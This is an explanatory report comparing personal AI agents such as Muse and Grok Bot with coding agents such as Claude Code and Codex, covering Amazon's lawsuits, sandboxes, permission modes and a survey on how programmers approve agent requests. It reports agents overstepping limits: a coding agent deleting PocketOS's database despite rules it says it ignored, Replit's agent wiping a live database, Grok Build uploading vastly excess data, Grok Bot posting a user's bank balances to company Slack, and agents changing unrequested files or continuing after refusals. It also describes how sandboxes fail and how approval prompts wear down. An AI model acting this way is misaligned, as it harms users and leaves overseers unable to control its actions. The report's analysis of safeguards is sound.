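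Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on how Comet works. The amended complaint is the latest reported step, and the contract claims remain undecided.

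Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Muse keeps passwords in separate storage, which answers only part of the second objection because it still stores them. Amazon argues that agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. That is reasonable for a service that resells meals, but less so for a customer who uses a tool to shop in their own account. Requiring agents to identify themselves seems fair in either case because it lets a site apply suitable checks, though the site could also use the information to shut out a competitor.

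Banks have raised similar objections. In October, large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' accounts, and that one agent had made an unauthorised call to a bank to file a complaint. Vogel reports that Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents, but White House adviser David Sacks argued that customers had shared their data willingly.

The August ruling may not protect all of these agents. Muse and dots run on their providers' cloud computers, so a provider's machine may contact the shop directly, which Perplexity's servers were said not to do. A court could still extend the ruling by treating the cloud computer as the user's tool.

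The ruling may also leave customers more exposed to claims that they broke a contract. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user also agreed to its conditions. In a notice shown to people using Muse, Amazon says that an unauthorised agent violates those conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". A user may therefore be breaking a contract with the shop even after giving the agent every permission it asked for.

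## How agents built for work differ

People who use an agent privately have to find out for themselves which shops and banks accept it. In a company, an administrator usually settles this for everyone, and the company bears the consequences of most mistakes. Developers of work agents, such as coding and office agents, can rely on these arrangements, which is a large part of why such agents often run with looser limits than would be sensible for personal use.

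### Muse and Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The table compares it with Muse, which runs errands for one person.

| | Muse | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The user, by choosing apps and levels of access | The programmer, within limits an administrator can fix for the whole organisation |
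| Who feels a mistake first | The user and people the user knows | The employer and its customers |
| What counts as success | An errand done the way the user wanted | Code that meets the request and passes the project's tests |
| Scope of memory | The user's life in general, including people they mention | Mostly one project, through instruction files such as CLAUDE.md |
| How work begins | On request, or with an unprompted suggestion | Usually when the programmer opens a session |
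| Undoing a mistake | Depends on the outside service, and nobody can undo a disclosure | Easy for files with saved versions, hard for a live database |

At work, the person first affected by an agent's mistake may not be the one who is legally liable for it. The mistakes can also be much larger. ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, describes a coding agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, watched but could do nothing. But a company can pay for backups, insurance and someone to repair the damage, whereas Robb could do very little once a stranger had his address.

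The row on success matters more than it may seem, because a personal agent's work is harder to check automatically. A programmer can often specify a correct result and have a computer check for it. An agent booking a dentist appointment could choose the right hour but also tell the receptionist about the user's anxiety medication, and a test of the calendar alone would miss the disclosure.

### Why coding agents need fewer prompts

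Suppose a programmer works on the booking page that dental practices use, and the page has started showing appointments an hour late. The programmer asks a coding agent to fix it, and the work might go like this:

1. The agent makes its changes on a separate copy of the code. The version control program Git keeps the earlier versions.
2. It runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that check the code. One of them might book ten o'clock and confirm that the page shows ten o'clock.
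3. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again.
4. The programmer reads a line-by-line list of the changes and decides whether to add them to the real product.

Only step 4 requires a person to decide something, and until then the agent's mistakes affect a copy. The person is also trained to read the agent's output.

Git doesn't protect everything on the computer, though. A command the agent runs at step 2 could delete an unrelated folder or send a password file to a stranger. Developers therefore put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox uses controls built into the operating system to restrict both. An agent with free network access could send out anything it could read, and one with free access to files might change the settings that restrict its network. Inside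 the sandbox, Claude Code can run commands without asking about each one.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic was evaluating its own tool, and the users were its own staff. It says the reduction was safe, but the 84% figure doesn't measure accidents.

Whether the reduction helps depends on which prompts the sandbox removes. Anthropic has also found that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's prompts, so in a session with 100 prompts, a user would refuse about seven. The sandbox would cut the 100 prompts to 16. In the best case, it removes only prompts the user would have approved, and the user refuses seven of the remaining 16, which is often enough to keep someone reading the prompts. If it removes prompts at random, the user sees only about one of the seven they would have refused, and the other six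 commands run without the user's approval, confined by the sandbox. This example is only an illustration, because the approval rate and the reduction in prompts come from separate measurements.

Sandboxes also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and along the routes where data was allowed to leave. An agent needs some such routes, if only to reach its language model. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (July 2026) describes a test in which the coding agent Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to its maker for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times less. A sandbox that permitted traffic to the maker would have let all of it through.

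A sandbox can also allow an agent too much access. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that gave Replit's coding agent write access to live systems during development work. Git could not have restored the data, because it stores versions of code and not the contents of a running database.

### Settings in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code users choose a permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

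| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading files, to explore before changing anything | They go to the user or an AI reviewer |
| Auto | Any action that passes an AI reviewer's checks | The reviewer can block them |
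| Don't ask | Only what the user approved beforehand | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few still need approval |

According to Anthropic, sessions start in Manual mode by default, and programmers can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut while they work. Someone might explore the booking page in Plan mode, then switch to Accept edits to repair it. Anthropic recommends Bypass permissions only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage.

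Users can add rules for particular tools. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule blocks a tool in every mode, even Bypass permissions. Ordinary program code enforces these rules, so nothing the model reads or writes can change them. Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows, so typing "stop asking for permission" into the chat doesn't change the mode. The PocketOS agent was also given written rules against destructive commands, but by its own account it ignored them.

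Administrators can overrule the programmer. When Anthropic released Auto mode as a preview, administrators could turn it off in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the desktop app, the mode was off until an organisation switched it on.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for what a command can access and who approves access beyond that. Wang and colleagues describe its default as a container with no network access, which they call safe but obstructive. A programmer whose project has to download a component would soon be blocked. They place Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, at the other extreme. When Codex needs to go beyond its workspace, the user can approve one action, give broader permission for the session or longer, or let an AI reviewer decide. OpenAI lets organisations manage the sandbox policies centrally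 and keep logs of what Codex did.

### How programmers decide what to allow

The case for looser limits rests partly on users being trained, so it matters how carefully they decide whether to refuse an agent permission. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, began with 18 interviews between June and August. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and the others in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. The researchers turned the main findings into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which excluded people who hadn't noticed an agent asking for any.

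Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

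These answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the share who have grown careless is higher. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. Still, the answers fit Anthropic's 93% approval rate, and they come from people who know what a command does. A private user who doesn't know would have even less reason to keep reading.

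The practitioners were somewhat more careful with riskier requests. About three-quarters checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. But 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission inside a controlled environment. That is reasonable if the environment is closed, but if it has access to a live database, as Replit's did, this willingness makes an accident more likely.

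Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory document. Permission checks would not have blocked these changes, because the users had allowed edits in those places. A programmer can usually find such changes in Git and reverse them, but when a personal agent adds an unrequested remark to an email, the recipient may read it before the user does.

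A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. The researchers don't assume that it broke them, since agents normally try another method when one is blocked. They recommend letting people refuse either a single action or the whole approach. For example, an agent told not to read a password file could still look for the password elsewhere, so a user may need to forbid anything that requires the password.

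In the same survey, 61.7% of these practitioners ruled out ever letting an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email or other personal information, even though they use agents regularly. This should worry the makers of personal agents, because email access is one of the first permissions such an agent requests. Programmers lose little by refusing it, since an agent can fix a booking page without a mailbox, so the result doesn't prove that these people would reject a personal agent. But it does mean that much of their experience with agents comes from work in which they had already denied agents access to their most private material.

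### Which methods work at home

**Sandboxes** carry over well from work agents to personal agents that handle files. Muse and dots already run on separate cloud computers, and an agent that sorts holiday photos could work in a closed folder with no network connection. Sandboxes help less with conversations, where the agent has to send something out to do its job. Muse could still have sent Robb's address to Usman from a perfect sandbox, because the sandbox would have had to let Marketplace messages through.

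**Version control** suits private documents and notes, but Git has nothing comparable for a sent message or a cancelled appointment.

**Tests** used for work agents are only partly useful for personal agents. After the agent books the dentist appointment, ordinary code could check that the calendar contains exactly one new appointment, that it falls next week and that the agent sent one message without attachments. These checks would catch a duplicate booking or an insurance letter attached by mistake, but not a diagnosis mentioned in the text of the message.

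"Don't ask" mode, which allows a short list of approved actions and automatically refuses everything else, may be the most useful feature to copy. A personal agent often works while its user is asleep, when a prompt either delays the task until morning or wakes someone who will answer it badly. In this mode, the agent could still look up free hours and write a draft overnight, then leave sending it until morning. A deny rule that holds in every mode would suit a user who never wants the agent to open private messages, whatever else they allow in a hurry.

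Private users have neither the training nor the administrator that a workplace provides. At work, an administrator can choose which connectors employees may use, restrict the riskier modes, read the logs and withdraw access when someone leaves. Private users have to do all of this themselves, usually without understanding many of the settings. The provider could supply a strict preset, but it also has a commercial interest in how much the agent does. A relative who is good with computers might help some people, but would see much of their private life.

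Companies also divide work between agents, and households could do the same. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five agents in the accounting department of SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called SpaceXAI. One sets up customer accounts, another prepares invoices, and each reports to a member of the accounting staff. At home, one agent could watch the bank account and another could arrange appointments, with separate memories and logins. The appointment agent then couldn't disclose the user's bank details to a dentist's office, but only if the software enforced the separation.

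### Would strict limits make a personal agent too tiresome?

People get a personal agent to save time, and every limit on it reduces the time saved. One of the interviewed programmers complained that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of being faster. Another said that following an agent too closely turns someone from a user of AI into its maintainer. Programmers are paid for the time they spend supervising an agent, but a person who has to supervise one while it books a dentist appointment could just as easily phone the practice.

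People also like the current products largely because they are easy to use. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) spent five days with Grok Bot, the personal and office agent from Musk's company, and concluded that its real novelty was its easy set-up. He connected an account by logging in as he would to any website. A system that first asked him to choose scopes, recipients and expiry dates would have lost that advantage, and he might have gone back to doing the work himself.

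A strict setting can also make an agent less safe, because people who find it unbearable may switch to the loosest one available. One of the interviewed programmers sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Many personal errands also have low stakes. A wrongly booked check-up is a much smaller problem than a deleted company database, so it can seem odd to put more safeguards on the check-up.

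This view is right about prompts but weaker as an objection to limits. Anthropic's sandbox removed 84% of the prompts by restricting what the agent could do, so a tighter boundary made that agent less tiresome. The dentist agent could work without any prompts if it could see only the free hours of one week and write only to the practice. Yan's experiment also gives some support for limits, since people still approved a large share of the overreach when they were asked more often.

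Deciding on the boundary is the hard part. A programmer's project folder is an obvious one, and the agent can often stay inside it for weeks, but private life has no equivalent. The dentist task needs one set of permissions and the insurance claim that follows needs another. A user who has to define a new boundary for each errand has only swapped one chore for another. Ready-made boundaries for common errands would help with the dentist, but probably not with the odd jobs people most want an agent for. For those, some extra questions seem unavoidable whenever the agent is about to share information or spend money. The agent can reasonably skip other questions when a mistake would do little harm, but a disclosure can be serious even when the errand is trivial.

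### A bank balance in the company Slack

The technology executive Shane Mac's agent, Grok Bot, posted his bank balances to his company's Slack chat under his name, or "As me", as he put it. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mac described the incident on X. The agent had posted the balances the Thursday before, probably 1 October 2026. The post, a "monthly financial audit", itemised his spending on a home gym in a barn, including drains for a septic tank and payments towards his credit cards.

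According to Mac's screenshots, he told the bot that it had just posted his personal checking account to the channel his company's executives use. It replied, "That's on me", and said it would check the channel and delete the message if it was still there. Colleagues who had already read the message would still know what it said.

Grok Bot has always combined personal and work uses. In August, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presented it as a team of "AI teammates" that work across apps and inboxes, and offered it to both individual subscribers and teams. The sample screen in SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) shows one bot that needs approval for a company presentation and another that has found the user a flat. McAteer used it for a daily briefing based on his own X account and for checking his employer's support tickets every 15 minutes. 24/7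 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) reports that on 30 September Musk publicised an update that added both bots shared with colleagues and a link to users' bank accounts.

*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. The maker's launch post confirms that bots share a computer. This explains how the same system could reach both the bank data and the Slack login, but not why the report went to that channel. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) says that the bots stop for approval before they send or publish anything. If so, either that check failed or Mac had given an approval that covered the post. Approving posts to Slack would have been sensible for a bot that reports to the executives about sales.

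Mac's agent was connected to Slack and to his bank account, and each connection was useful in its own setting. A bot that prepares a monthly financial audit should probably send it to the executives if it works for a company, but at home it should send it only to the person whose money it is. Mac's employer could have limited what the bot did in Slack, but had no reason to know about his bank account. His bank could see that he had connected an agent, but not that the agent could also write to his colleagues. Only Mac could have noticed that it had both kinds of access.

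The words "As me" point to another problem. Grok Bot is also sold through Cursor, and in *Grok Bot*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user explains that messages sent through Cursor's Slack connector appear under the name of whoever is logged in. He solved this by creating a separate Slack account for the bot, so his colleagues can see that software wrote the message. A company could also keep such an account out of its executives' channel, which it can't do with an agent that posts as one of the executives.

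A separate account, however, would only have changed where the audit could go. To keep the bank data from every colleague, Mac would have needed one agent for his money and another for his job, on different computers and with no shared memory or logins. He would then have had to set up both agents and remember which one to ask, whereas these products are sold on the convenience of a single assistant that knows everything.

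Five weeks before the incident, Musk had encouraged a user who was thinking of connecting Grok Bot to a bank account. "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole," he wrote, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User Willing to Give* (2026) reports. A company can reimburse a user when an agent pays the wrong bill, but money probably can't undo the harm to Mac, because his colleagues would still know how much money he has.
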